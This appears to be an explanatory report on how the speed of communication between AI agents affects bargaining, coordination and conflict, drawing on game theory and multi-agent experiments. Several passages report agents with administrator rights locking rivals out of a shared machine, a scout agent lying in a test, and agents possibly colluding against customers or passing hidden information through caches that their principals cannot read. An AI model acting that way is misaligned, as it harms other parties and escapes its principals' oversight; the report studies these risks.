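# Communication speed between AI systems and its effect on cooperation and conflict

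## What communication speed means and how far AI systems exceed people

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and can send messages and take actions. It acts on behalf of a person or an organisation, which economists call its principal. When agents with different principals meet, for example over a supply contract or a server that both need, they can talk, bargain, strike a deal or obstruct each other as their principals would have done, but much faster. If two AI systems can exchange in a minute what human negotiators exchange in a month, are they more likely to agree or to fight?

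Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned in August 2026 that exchanges between AI agents could plausibly outnumber those involving people before anyone understands what makes the exchanges between agents go well. The warning appears in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems*, which describes experiments where groups of agents worked together or got in each other's way.

In this report, coordination means that agents fit their actions together, whether or not outsiders benefit. Rescue teams and price-fixing rings both coordinate. Collusion is coordination that benefits the parties at the expense of outsiders. Conflict means that agents spend resources to harm or block one another when a deal would leave both better off. This includes a lawsuit that costs two firms more than the sum in dispute, but not hard bargaining. Escalation is a sequence of responses in which each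 is more harmful than the last.

### Throughput, latency and other clocks

"Speed" covers several things that can change separately. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a survey of how machines and people might learn to cooperate, distinguishes bandwidth from latency. Bandwidth, or throughput, is the amount of information a channel carries per unit of time. Smoke signals and ships' flags have very low bandwidth, so they can carry a small set of fixed messages but would not work for a complex legal agreement. Links between servers in a data centre have far more bandwidth than human language.

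Latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. A signal to Mars takes between three and 23 minutes, depending on the planets' positions, and higher throughput does not shorten this delay. NASA's engineers therefore cannot steer the Perseverance rover in real time. They send it general directions, and the rover finds its own way. Dafoe and colleagues also cite the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when messages between Washington and Moscow could take more than 12 hours to process. The two governments afterwards installed their hotline to cut the delay.

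An electrical signal crosses the Atlantic in a fraction of a second, so people and procedures accounted for nearly all of those 12 hours, as is typical. The delay a negotiator or a general experiences is the reaction lag, the time between one side's action and the other side's response, including the time it takes to notice and decide. Between two agents in neighbouring data centres, transit takes milliseconds and thinking makes up most of the lag.

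Action time, as distinct from communication time, is the time needed to carry out a step that is hard to undo, such as a trade, a lockout or a strike. A government can send a warning in seconds but may need weeks to move an army. The gap is much smaller for software. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents with administrator rights on a shared machine shut out rivals by disabling their user accounts, which takes one command.

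A person can negotiate seriously with only one counterpart at a time, while a principal with enough money can run hundreds of copies of a model at once. Running copies raises total throughput but doesn't shorten the thinking time in any single conversation, so it saves time only when the work can be split into parts. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product that uses several copies of a model to research different parts of a question. Using tools in parallel cut its research time by up to 90% on complex queries, though the whole system used about 15 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a simple chat. A buyer could similarly use copies to approach 200 suppliers at once, but they wouldn't speed up haggling with any one supplier, because each offer has to wait for the reply to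 the previous one.

### Measured rates for people and models

*Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech in all of them conveys roughly 39 bits per second. One bit is enough information to settle a choice between two equally likely options. The languages range from 5 to 8 bits per syllable, according to CNRS's *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, so the listener is in effect guessing the next syllable from among 32 possibilities in the least dense language and 256 in the densest. Speakers of denser languages say fewer syllables per second. A rate of 39 bits per second works out to about eight syllables per second in the least dense language and five in the densest.

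People speak English at about 150 words a minute in conversation. Adults read ordinary prose faster, at roughly 240 words a minute. Writing is far slower than either, especially when a lawyer has to take responsibility for the text.

The independent testing company Artificial Analysis measured OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 45 to 49 tokens per second (*GPT-6 Astra*) and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 55 to 69 (*Claude Fable 5.1*). A token averages about three quarters of an English word, so GPT-6 Astra writes about 2,100 words a minute, or 14 times the speed of speech.

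Those are standard speeds, and customers can now buy faster ones. In August, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, could reach 750 tokens per second on Cerebras chips, up to 14 times its normal rate, for a small group of customers. On October 1, the chipmaker Nvidia announced a fast mode for GPT-6 Astra, open to all users of OpenAI's programming interface. Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, puts the gain at up to eight times. Some other models are even faster, such as Celeris-1, which wrote 1,581 tokens per second in the early-November edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*. Celeris-1 has no score on the company's intelligence index, and the fastest model that does, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, scored 14, while the leaders scored about 60. Before the ultrafast modes, a principal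 who wanted that kind of speed had to negotiate through a much less capable model.

Models read even faster than they write, because the hardware can process all the tokens of a prompt in parallel but has to produce a reply one token at a time. Epoch AI, a research group, timed how long several OpenAI and Anthropic models took to begin a one-word answer as the prompt grew longer. An extra 10,000 tokens, which would take a person half an hour to read, added between 0.07 and 0.32 seconds. With a prompt of about 850,000 tokens, GPT-6.1 Sol started its answer after 15 seconds. A person would need more than five working days to read the same text. These times don't show how long a model needs to weigh what it reads, because Epoch's prompt told the models not to think and simply to reply "OK".

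Measured in bits, the ratio between models and people depends heavily on how one counts. If a model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,000, a token can carry at most 17.6 bits, and 47 tokens a second would carry about 830 bits, or 21 times as many as speech. But most tokens are easy to guess from the words before them, and in ordinary English a token carries only a few bits. At four bits per token, the model's lead falls to less than five times. This count understates the lead, because the figure for speech makes little allowance for context, even though listeners can also guess much of what comes next. Comparing words with words avoids the problem and gives the factor of 14 again. All these comparisons are rough. Bits measure how unpredictable a message is, not how useful it is (a random string of letters has a high bit count), a syllable count leaves out tone and hesitation, and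 much of what a reasoning model writes is private working that never reaches the other side.

### Passing internal states instead of text

Models can communicate with each other without words. When a language model reads a text, it turns each token into long lists of numbers and passes them through a stack of layers. In most current models, many of those layers compute two lists for every token: a key, which governs when later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which holds the information they take from it. The model stores these keys and values in a key-value cache so that it does not have to reprocess the whole text for each new token it writes.

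When one model explains something to another in text, the sender writes the explanation token by token, at each step keeping one token and dropping alternatives that were almost as likely. The receiver reads the text and builds its own cache from scratch. *Cache-to-Cache* (2025) presents a method that skips the text. It converts the sender's cache into a form the receiver can use, because different models arrange the numbers in their caches differently. It then fuses the converted cache with the receiver's own, and the receiver writes its answer from the combination. In tests on diverse tasks and several pairings of models, this method was more efficient than exchanging text and gave consistently better results.

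The method sends far more data than text does, so it benefits models that are close together. A mid-sized open model with 36 layers might store eight keys and eight values of 128 numbers per token in each layer, at two bytes a number. Each token then takes up about 147 kilobytes, compared with four or five bytes as plain text, and a 500-word message takes up nearly 100 megabytes. A data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second moves that in 0.08 seconds. A home connection of 50 megabits per second needs 16 seconds, slightly longer than GPT-6 Astra takes to write the message out in words.

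A more serious obstacle arises when agents work for rival principals. The cache entries for each token reflect everything the model read before it, including the principal's instructions, which may state the worst price the principal would accept. An agent can leave that price out of a letter, but removing every trace of it from a cache is much harder, and the principal, who cannot read a cache, has no easy way to check. This kind of channel therefore looks best suited to copies working for one principal, and least suited to counterparties with something to hide from each other.

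### What slows agents down

Reasoning slows AI systems the most. Current models write out private working before they answer, and users can choose how much of it they pay for. Artificial Analysis measured the wait before the first word of GPT-6 Astra's answer as 3 seconds at low effort, 6 at medium, 37 at high and 200 at maximum. The model's score on the company's intelligence index rose from 43 at low effort to 52 at medium, but only to 57 at maximum, so the last five points required a wait more than 30 times as long. Claude Fable 5.2 at maximum effort, which led the late-November edition of Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard*, was about as slow. It took 198 seconds to begin an answer and 41.5 minutes on average to finish one of the index's tasks. A quick agent and a careful agent may well be the same model on different settings, and in a contest where the first answer wins, a principal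 has a reason to pick a setting with less reasoning.

Memory is another limit. GPT-6 Astra can take into account a million tokens of text at one time, or about 1,500 pages. Two agents talking without a pause would fill this context in six hours at 47 tokens per second, or in 22 minutes at 750. After that, a person or a program has to shorten the record, and tools often do so well before the limit. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's programming tool Codex by default condenses its history before it reaches 272,000 tokens. A summary may omit a small concession that one side made early on and expects the other to remember.

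People hold meetings because an hour of discussion can save months of misdirected work. Anthropic points out that for agents, by contrast, "transmitting context is about as costly as acting on it". A model takes as long to write a thousand tokens of explanation as a thousand tokens of program code, and the principal pays the same for both. An agent could often carry out its plan in the time it would take to explain it to a colleague. Fast, cheap messages therefore do not guarantee that agents will talk before they act, because acting is also fast and cheap.

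### A negotiation, timed

Suppose two firms negotiate a contract in 20 rounds. In every round, each side sends one 500-word message, and every message answers the one before it. That makes 40 messages and 20,000 words.

A human negotiator needs about two minutes to read a 500-word message. If considering it takes another 10 minutes and drafting a reply takes 25, each message takes 37 minutes and the whole exchange takes 25 hours of work. In practice, nobody replies immediately. If the firms manage one round per working day, they finish in four weeks.

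An AI agent running GPT-6 Astra at medium effort spends 6 seconds on reasoning and 14.5 seconds writing a 500-word message, which is about 667 tokens. By the last message, the record has grown to about 27,000 tokens, but Epoch's fitted curve for this model implies that rereading all of it takes only about half a second.

| Negotiators | Time per message | Time for 40 messages |
|---|---|---|
| People, one round per working day | half a day | 4 weeks |
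| People working without a break | 37 minutes | 25 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 215 seconds | 2 hours 23 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 20 seconds | 14 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort, eight times faster | 2.6 seconds | 1 minute 42 seconds |
| Celeris-1 | 1 second | 40 seconds |

The row for the eightfold speed-up is a best case, because "up to eight times" applies only to generating tokens, not to queues or network delays. Even so, an agent available to firms today could complete a month's correspondence in under two minutes. The table also shows that much of the advantage comes from not waiting, since agents at maximum effort are only 10 times faster than people who work without a break but nearly 300 times faster than people who answer once a day.

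Cost is not a major obstacle. OpenAI charges $10 per million tokens that GPT-6 Astra reads and $50 per million that it writes. The 40 messages cost $1.33. If each agent rereads the entire record before every message, that adds $5.20 at full price, and private reasoning at medium effort adds about 50 cents, so the two firms together pay roughly $7. At maximum effort, the reasoning costs about $18 and the total is about $25, the price of a few minutes of a lawyer's time. A principal who insists on reading every offer before it is sent will slow the process far more than the cost of tokens will.

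### What faster messages leave unsolved

The 40 messages may still not end in a contract. Bargaining can fail even when a deal exists that both sides would prefer to no deal, and game theory has two main explanations for this.

Private information, which one side has and the other does not, can prevent a deal that would benefit both. If a seller would accept as little as $80 and a buyer would pay up to $100, any price in between suits both. But the seller can gain by pretending that the minimum is $95, and the buyer by pretending that the limit is $85. If both stick to these claims, they make no deal. Such claims are cheap talk, meaning statements that anyone can make freely and that bind no one. Dafoe and colleagues observe that cheap talk generally works better the more closely the parties' interests align, and that when interests conflict, each side has reason to deceive and to fear deception.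 Sending such statements a hundred times faster does not make them more believable, but a message that is hard to fake can help.

In a commitment problem, by contrast, a deal that both sides want fails because one of them cannot be trusted to keep it later. A customer will not pay in advance if the supplier could take the money and deliver nothing, even when both understand each other's position perfectly.

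The prisoner's dilemma shows the difficulty in its simplest form. Two players, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. A does better by defecting either way, and so does B, so both defect and each gets 1 when each could have had 3. Dafoe and colleagues stress that better communication doesn't help in this game, because neither player lacks any information. A binding conditional promise would help. If A can commit to cooperate if B does and defect otherwise, B gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so B does best to cooperate. A fast channel can carry such a promise,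 but something else has to make it binding.

Players who expect to meet again can also sustain cooperation by making each move depend on the other's last one. How well this works depends on the discount rate, which is how much less a payoff is worth to someone for each unit of time it is delayed. At 10% a year, $100 due in 12 months is worth about $91 today, while $100 due in a minute is worth almost exactly $100. Speed changes the incentives by shortening the wait between a move and its consequences.

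Dafoe and colleagues report that some prominent scholars of conflict think rational parties fail to cooperate only because of information problems or commitment problems. (Others add disputes over indivisible things.) If those two problems are the only causes, faster communication can affect cooperation between rational agents only by changing what they know or what they can commit to. Real agents also make mistakes, and speed may affect how many they make and how far the damage spreads before anyone steps in.

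### Three expectations

People who expect speed to help cooperation argue that it lets agents exchange more information. Agents that can trade 40 messages in 15 minutes can try combinations of terms that tired negotiators would never get to, and can clear up a misunderstanding before either side acts on it. They can also confirm a plan back and forth to try to make it common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. And if they notice cheating within seconds, the cheater has less time to benefit from it.

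The same facts can also support a more pessimistic forecast. If one side can lock the other out with a single command, whichever moves first may leave the other unable to respond, and each side knows the other could do this. Two systems that each respond to the other's latest move could escalate through a dozen steps before a person has read the first alert. Agents might also reach agreements with each other that harm their customers.

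A third expectation is that the outcome depends on what else speeds up, and the timings of current models give it good support. The outcome seems to depend on how many replies fit into the time a harmful step takes. Suppose a supplier wants to cut off a customer. If people need a week to arrange this and answer letters within a day, they can exchange several letters before any harm occurs. Agents can cut the customer off in a second with one command, but a reply at medium effort takes them 20 seconds, so not even one reply fits, although they communicate far faster than people. If the cutoff took an hour to come into force, the same agents could exchange 176 messages first at medium effort, or 16 at maximum effort.

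## What more messages do for shared plans and shared beliefs

Being able to exchange 176 messages in the hour before a cutoff helps agents only if each side has some reason to believe what the other writes, which is more likely when their interests align.

Suppose two agents have to run a job together on server X or server Y, and the job fails unless both pick the same one. If one writes "I'm going to X", the other can believe it, because an agent headed for Y would only hurt itself by claiming X. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent gains if the other cooperates, whether or not it intends to cooperate itself. It would write "I will cooperate" either way, so the other agent can't learn anything about its intentions from the message.

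Most negotiations fall between these cases. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much a biased adviser can convey. In its best-known example, the adviser knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener wants to act on exactly that number, while the adviser wants the listener to act on a number that is higher by a bias b. The listener would discount any exact figure as inflated, so the adviser can credibly send only rough categories, such as "low" or "high". The number of categories N has to satisfy 2N(N − 1)b < 1. A bias of 0.01 allows seven categories, a bias of 0.05 allows three, and a bias of 0.25 allows only one, which gives the listener no information. Three categories carry at most 1.6 bits, however fast the link is. *The Art of Conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) shows that a conversation can convey somewhat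 more than a single message. The conversation needs the right structure, though, and a faster link doesn't provide that by itself.

People cooperate more than this theory predicts. *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) combined 45 results from experiments with games like the prisoner's dilemma. Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, so the average participant who could talk cooperated more than roughly 84% of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a much larger effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46). The figure for written messages is the better guide to AI agents, which have no faces or voices to read.

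### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

Agents with the same goal can still fail to act together if their messages might get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analysed a well-known puzzle in which two divisions of an army camp on separate hills. They will win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through a messenger, who takes an hour to make the trip and may be captured. Neither general will attack without being sure that the other will too.

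General A sends "Attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A doesn't know it arrived, so B sends a confirmation. Now B doesn't know whether the confirmation arrived, so A has to confirm it, and so on, and no number of messages is enough. To see why, suppose some plan guaranteed a joint attack, and take the version that needs the fewest delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other must attack even if that message is lost. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the assumption that the plan used the fewest. The only remaining possibility is a plan with no messages, but then B would never hear of the attack.

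Each delivered message adds one level of knowledge. After the first, B knows the plan; after the second, A knows that B knows it; after the third, B knows that A knows that B knows it. A guaranteed joint attack requires common knowledge, which means all of these levels. There are infinitely many, so a faster channel adds levels more quickly but never reaches them all.

Real generals would settle for a high probability of attacking together, and Halpern and Moses note that this is easy to arrange. If each message has a 1 in 100 chance of being lost, independently of the others, five copies of an order will all be lost once in 10 billion attempts on average. A computer can send five copies in milliseconds, while a general with one messenger has only a night to send them. Extra copies don't help if they all travel over the same cable and it is cut.

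Uncertain delay causes a similar problem even when every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider a channel that delivers each message either at once or after exactly ε seconds. The sender must wait ε seconds to be sure that the receiver has the message. The receiver can't tell how long the message took, so it must allow for the possibility that the sender is still waiting. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge.

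If both sides know that every message takes exactly ε seconds, however, its contents become common knowledge ε seconds after it is sent. A shared clock also works if each message includes the time it was sent and both sides know the longest possible delay. The obstacle is uncertainty about the delay rather than its length, so a letter known to take exactly one day could create common knowledge, while a data packet that takes anywhere from 1 to 30 milliseconds could not without such a clock.

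Real clocks and message delivery times are never exact, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, no practical system can make a new fact common knowledge. A system can still guarantee that all agents act within a known interval of one another. If a broadcast reaches them all within 20 milliseconds of one another, they can all act within 20 milliseconds. That is close enough for a joint press release, but perhaps not for a trade that a rival could exploit during the gap. Because agents' reasoning time can vary by seconds, they would do better to act at an agreed clock time than when the message arrives.

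### Confirmations that make things worse

Extra messages can prevent coordination that a single message would have achieved. Rubinstein (1989) presented this in *The Electronic Mail Game* as a paradox closely related to the generals' problem. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, *Rubinstein's Proof*, two players, Lizzi and Joanna, each choose A or B. A is the right choice on ordinary days, which have a probability of 0.51, and B is right on special days. Only Lizzi learns which kind of day it is. On special days, her computer sends a message to Joanna's computer, which automatically confirms it. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message gets lost.

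Suppose each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. If both players make the right choice for the day, each gets 2. A player who chooses B while the other chooses A loses 4, and players get nothing in every other case.

On an ordinary day Lizzi chooses A. If Joanna receives no message, the day is ordinary with a probability of 99%, so she also chooses A. If Lizzi receives no confirmation on a special day, either her message or Joanna's confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the message did (50.25%), because a confirmation can get lost only if the message arrived. Joanna therefore chooses A with a probability of more than half. If Lizzi chose B, she would lose about 1 on average even in the best case, so she chooses A. If Joanna receives the message but nothing after her confirmation, she faces the same odds about Lizzi, and the same reasoning applies after each further confirmation.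 Even after 50 confirmations, both players still choose A although they know that B is right.

Without automatic confirmations, the players could do much better. Lizzi could choose B on special days, and Joanna could choose B whenever a message arrives. They would then match on 99% of special days, and Lizzi would earn 1.94 on average. Few people would follow the longer chain of reasoning to its end, but a careful AI agent might. Designers can avoid this problem by fixing in advance how many confirmations agents send and which one makes the plan final.

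### How many messages it takes to agree on a fact

Agents also need to agree about facts, such as how likely a shipment is to arrive late. The economist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two honest agents share a prior (the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence) and update their beliefs by the rules of probability, their estimates must be equal once those estimates are common knowledge. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asked how long two such agents must talk to reach agreement.

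In the simplest procedure, the agents take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. Aaronson proved that their estimates come within ε of each other, except with probability p, after at most 1/(pε²) messages. The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate over all the situations the agents might be in. This average can't exceed 1, and it never falls as the agents learn. While the estimates still differ by more than ε with a probability of at least p, every message raises the average by more than pε², so there can be at most 1/(pε²) such messages. This limit doesn't depend on how much each agent knows.

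Suppose two agents want their estimates to be within 0.1 of each other nine times out of ten. Then ε and p are both 0.1, and the agents need at most 1/(0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 messages. Each message is a single number, so the agents spend nearly all the time thinking. The rows for GPT-6 Astra use the measured waits before its first word.

| Who is talking | Time per message | Time for 1,000 messages |
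|---|---|---|
| People, two messages per working day | half a day | about 2 years |
| People in one room | 1 minute | 17 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 200 seconds | 56 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 6 seconds | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort, eight times faster | 0.75 seconds | 12.5 minutes |

Narrowing the gap to 0.01 takes up to 100,000 messages, which would take the correspondents two centuries and the fastest agents 21 hours. Faster communication brings closer agreement, but with diminishing returns, since a hundredfold speed-up makes the agreement only ten times as close.

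The bound is a maximum, and choosing better messages can help more than using a faster channel. Aaronson built an example in which reaching agreement by announcing estimates takes nearly 1/ε² messages, while a different procedure takes only two. Negotiators usually have to agree on several quantities, such as price and delivery date, and *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends bounds of this kind to that case.

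Agents can also agree without being accurate. Two agents that ignore all their evidence and answer "50%" agree immediately. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) examines a version in which agents tell each other which action they expect to be best. The payoff from their agreement falls exponentially with the number of bits the problem requires.

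The computation agents need to do may be harder than exchanging the messages. Aaronson also designed a procedure for agents with limited computing power, but its number of steps grows exponentially in 1/(p³ε⁶). In the shipment example, that exponent is a billion, so the procedure would take far more steps than any computer could run.

Aaronson concluded that people keep disagreeing mainly because they don't share a prior. Two copies of one AI model may come close to sharing one, because they differ only in what they have read since training, so the theorem should describe them better than it describes people. It fits models from rival companies less well. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment* (2025) drops the assumption of a shared prior and measures how far two agents' priors are from the nearest single distribution that both could adopt. The agents must also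 be honest, and a buyer and a seller often have reasons not to be.

### Problems that outgrow any channel

Agreeing on an estimate can take far fewer messages than finding the right answer. Aaronson points out that if an answer depends in an arbitrary way on n bits held by each of two agents, they need to exchange on the order of n bits to approximate it. A channel 14 times faster can therefore handle a problem about 14 times as large in the same time.

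More messages help much less with some problems. Nisan and Segal (2006), in *The Communication Requirements of Efficient Allocations and Supporting Prices*, studied how agents can divide items to maximize total value. An item's value may depend on what comes with it, as a left shoe's value depends on the right one. In the worst case, two agents must exchange at least one bit for every way of choosing half the items. Each of these bundles may be worth a lot or a little independently of the others, so an agent has no shorter way to describe what it wants.

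Twenty items require about 185,000 bits, 40 require 138 billion, and 60 require 118 million billion. Each additional item roughly doubles the number of bits, so a channel 14 times faster can handle only about four more items in the same time. The negotiation that shrank from four weeks to 1 minute 42 seconds became about 24,000 times faster, and a speedup of that size allows for 14 or 15 more items. A data-centre link of 10 gigabits per second could carry the bits for 40 items in 14 seconds, but would need 137 days for 60 and about 340,000 years for 80.

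More participants can have the same effect as more items. *How Long to Equilibrium?* (Hart and Mansour, 2010) considers players who each know only their own payoffs and want to reach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. The number of bits they need to exchange grows exponentially with the number of players. With two options each, ten players can produce 1,024 combinations of moves, and 30 can produce more than a billion.

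Hart and Mansour also showed that the task is far easier if the goal is a correlated equilibrium, in which players act on a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and nobody gains by ignoring it. The number of bits needed to reach one grows only polynomially with the number of players. Agents can also send fewer messages if they accept a good deal instead of the best one. Real preferences are usually simpler than the worst case, too. For example, a lorry is worth much the same whatever else is in the contract.

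### Experiments that ration talk

Several research teams have varied how much AI agents can say to each other. *Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) simulated a band of hunter-gatherers with eight agents running on GPT-5-mini. The agents could gather plants alone, hunt together, share food, rob one another and have children. Two agents cared only about themselves, two about their families, two about those who helped in return, and two about everyone.

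In the standard version, the agents had two rounds for talking and sharing before each round of action. When Zhou and colleagues cut this to one, family-minded agents or their descendants survived to the end in none of four runs, down from six of eight. These agents usually wanted an explicit signal before joining a hunt, and with one round they often didn't get it. The agents who returned favours survived in three of four runs, up from two of eight, because they quickly picked out trustworthy partners. The evidence is thin, since chance alone would produce a fall as steep as the family-minded agents' about 3% of the time, and a rise like the other group's about 15% of the time. The cut also removed an opportunity to share food, so talk may not explain the whole difference.

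*CollabSim* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on four team tasks with and without limits on messages. In an investment game, three agents could put money into a private account or into a group fund that paid more if everyone contributed. The limit allowed each agent one message per five actions. Some agents had plain instructions, while others also received advice based on teamwork research. The table shows the share of investments that went to the group fund.

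| Model | Plain instructions: normal → limited | Teamwork advice: normal → limited |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 61.2% → 0% | 82.9% → 5% |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% → 0% | 56.8% → 83.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.5% → 0% | 3.7% → 1.8% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0% → 0% | 83.1% → 6.7% |

Cooperation collapsed under the limit for Llama and for the advised Claude agents. Most of the other groups had barely cooperated without it, and the advised Qwen agents cooperated more with it, although Chen and colleagues describe a drop in all four models. In another task, one agent had to describe a route on a map while its partner drew it. With plain instructions and a limit of six words per message, accuracy fell for Qwen but rose slightly for GPT-5.5 and Claude. In the logs of the investment game, agents also used their messages to agree on keeping their money private, because the private return was "too reliable to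 risk on the group pot", so they cooperated less even though they understood each other well.

In *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025), each agent sent one message before every choice. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents running on Llama 4 Maverick cooperated more when they could exchange messages in English, while GPT-4o agents cooperated slightly less. The second game rewarded two agents for choosing the same option, though each preferred a different one. In repeated play, agents of both models matched less often with messages than without, although cheap-talk theory suggests that messages should help. One message each may be too few, because if both agents argue for their preferred option, neither can give way in a second message. Both models are also well behind today's.

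What agents tell each other may matter more than how much they say. *Intelligence is in the Interaction* (Chopra, 2026) describes six AI fishing companies that shared a stock of about 2,500 fish for 35 rounds. In one version, the agents told their neighbours what they had decided and why. In the other, they said how their behaviour would change if conditions changed, and a program combined these statements before each agent's next decision. The stock crashed below 200 in both versions. It stood at 29 after the crash when agents shared decisions and reasons, because some held back while others fished harder. It recovered to 701 when they shared conditional statements, and the companies' total profit was 74% higher. Chopra is promoting the method, so an independent test would be valuable.

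### Agents with plenty of bandwidth

In an August 2026 Anthropic study, 45 agents running on Claude Mythos Preview shared a forum that hardly limited their communication. They looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects and checked each other's findings. The group found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. But the group used about four times as many tokens, and half of the flaws it found were outside the core code that the separate agents had been told to search. Within the core code, the two methods found a similar number of flaws per token. The forum helped most by letting agents choose where to search and specialise.

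In bug hunting, one agent's mistake doesn't spoil another's work. Anthropic also asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, which required their code to fit together. In the groups of 80, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but completed few of them, because the changes often conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents completed most of theirs, largely by avoiding each other's files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and finished changes. Assigning roles or appointing one agent as chief executive made little difference, and all the games were bad.

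Copies of one model can also get in each other's way by thinking alike. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same time gave their separate lines of work the same name. Thinking alike helps agents make the same choice without communicating, but hinders them when they need to make different ones.

More messages also create more chances to mislead. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent used reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, to choose between options such as two routes. The reports overlapped, so an agent that compared them carefully could catch the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Claude Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%.

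Agents can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a truthful colleague. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates, and let them discuss it before voting. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts got nearly every case right, so the groups failed to pass on or weigh facts they already held between them. Human groups make the same mistake, but unlike people, copies that work for one principal can give all their documents to one agent, which can read them in seconds and decide alone.

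## How quick retaliation changes the incentive to cheat

In a prisoner's dilemma, the prospect of retaliation can give agents that work for rival principals a reason to cooperate if they keep dealing with each other. Faster agents can retaliate sooner. These agents can't hand all their documents to one agent and let it decide, and messages alone don't give them a reason to cooperate.

### How long a cheater goes unpunished

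Suppose two agents play the same prisoner's dilemma as before, but continuously. Each agent earns 3 a day while both cooperate (R, for reward), 1 a day while both defect (P, for punishment), and 5 a day while it defects and the other cooperates (T, for temptation). Each cooperates until it sees the other defect, and then defects forever.

A cheater earns T until the other side reacts, which takes the reaction lag L, and P from then on. At a discount rate of r, a dollar that arrives after L days is worth δ = e^(−rL) dollars today. Cooperating forever is worth R/r in today's money, and cheating is worth (T(1 − δ) + Pδ)/r. Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

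δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With these payoffs, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5, so cooperation can last if L is at most ln 2/r, or about 0.69/r. At a discount rate of 10% a day, the other side has to react within 6.9 days.

| Reaction lag | Value of cheating | Value of cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 48.0 | 30 |
| 7 days | 30.1 | 30 |
| 1 day | 13.8 | 30 |
| 1 hour | 10.2 | 30 |
| 20 seconds | 10.0 | 30 |

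Two firms that expect to do business with each other for a long time gain little from reacting in seconds, because reacting within a day already makes cheating unprofitable. Speed matters more when the relationship may be short. If the agents don't mind waiting for money but their dealings could end at any moment, r is one divided by the time they expect to have left. People who take a day to react can then sustain cooperation only if they expect at least another 35 hours together, compared with 29 seconds for agents that react in 20 seconds.

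A firm's incentive to cheat depends on how quickly its partner reacts, so buying a faster agent reduces the partner's incentive but not the firm's own. Suppose one firm uses an agent that reacts in 20 seconds, while the other relies on a committee that meets every two weeks. The firm with the committee has no reason to cheat, but the firm with the agent can make 40 by cheating and only 30 by cooperating.

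The condition also assumes that the gain from cheating builds up gradually. If an agent can take everything with one command, even instant retaliation comes too late. In this example, lasting cooperation is worth 20 more than lasting defection, so a single theft worth more than 20 leaves the thief better off even if the victim reacts instantly. Meeting the condition makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each agent expects the other to defect whatever happens, both do best by defecting.

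### Sixty-second dilemmas

In theory, retaliation works less well if both players know when the game will end. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect in it. Since nothing they do in the round before can change that, they defect in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. By this argument, playing faster shouldn't make cooperation more likely in a game with a known end.

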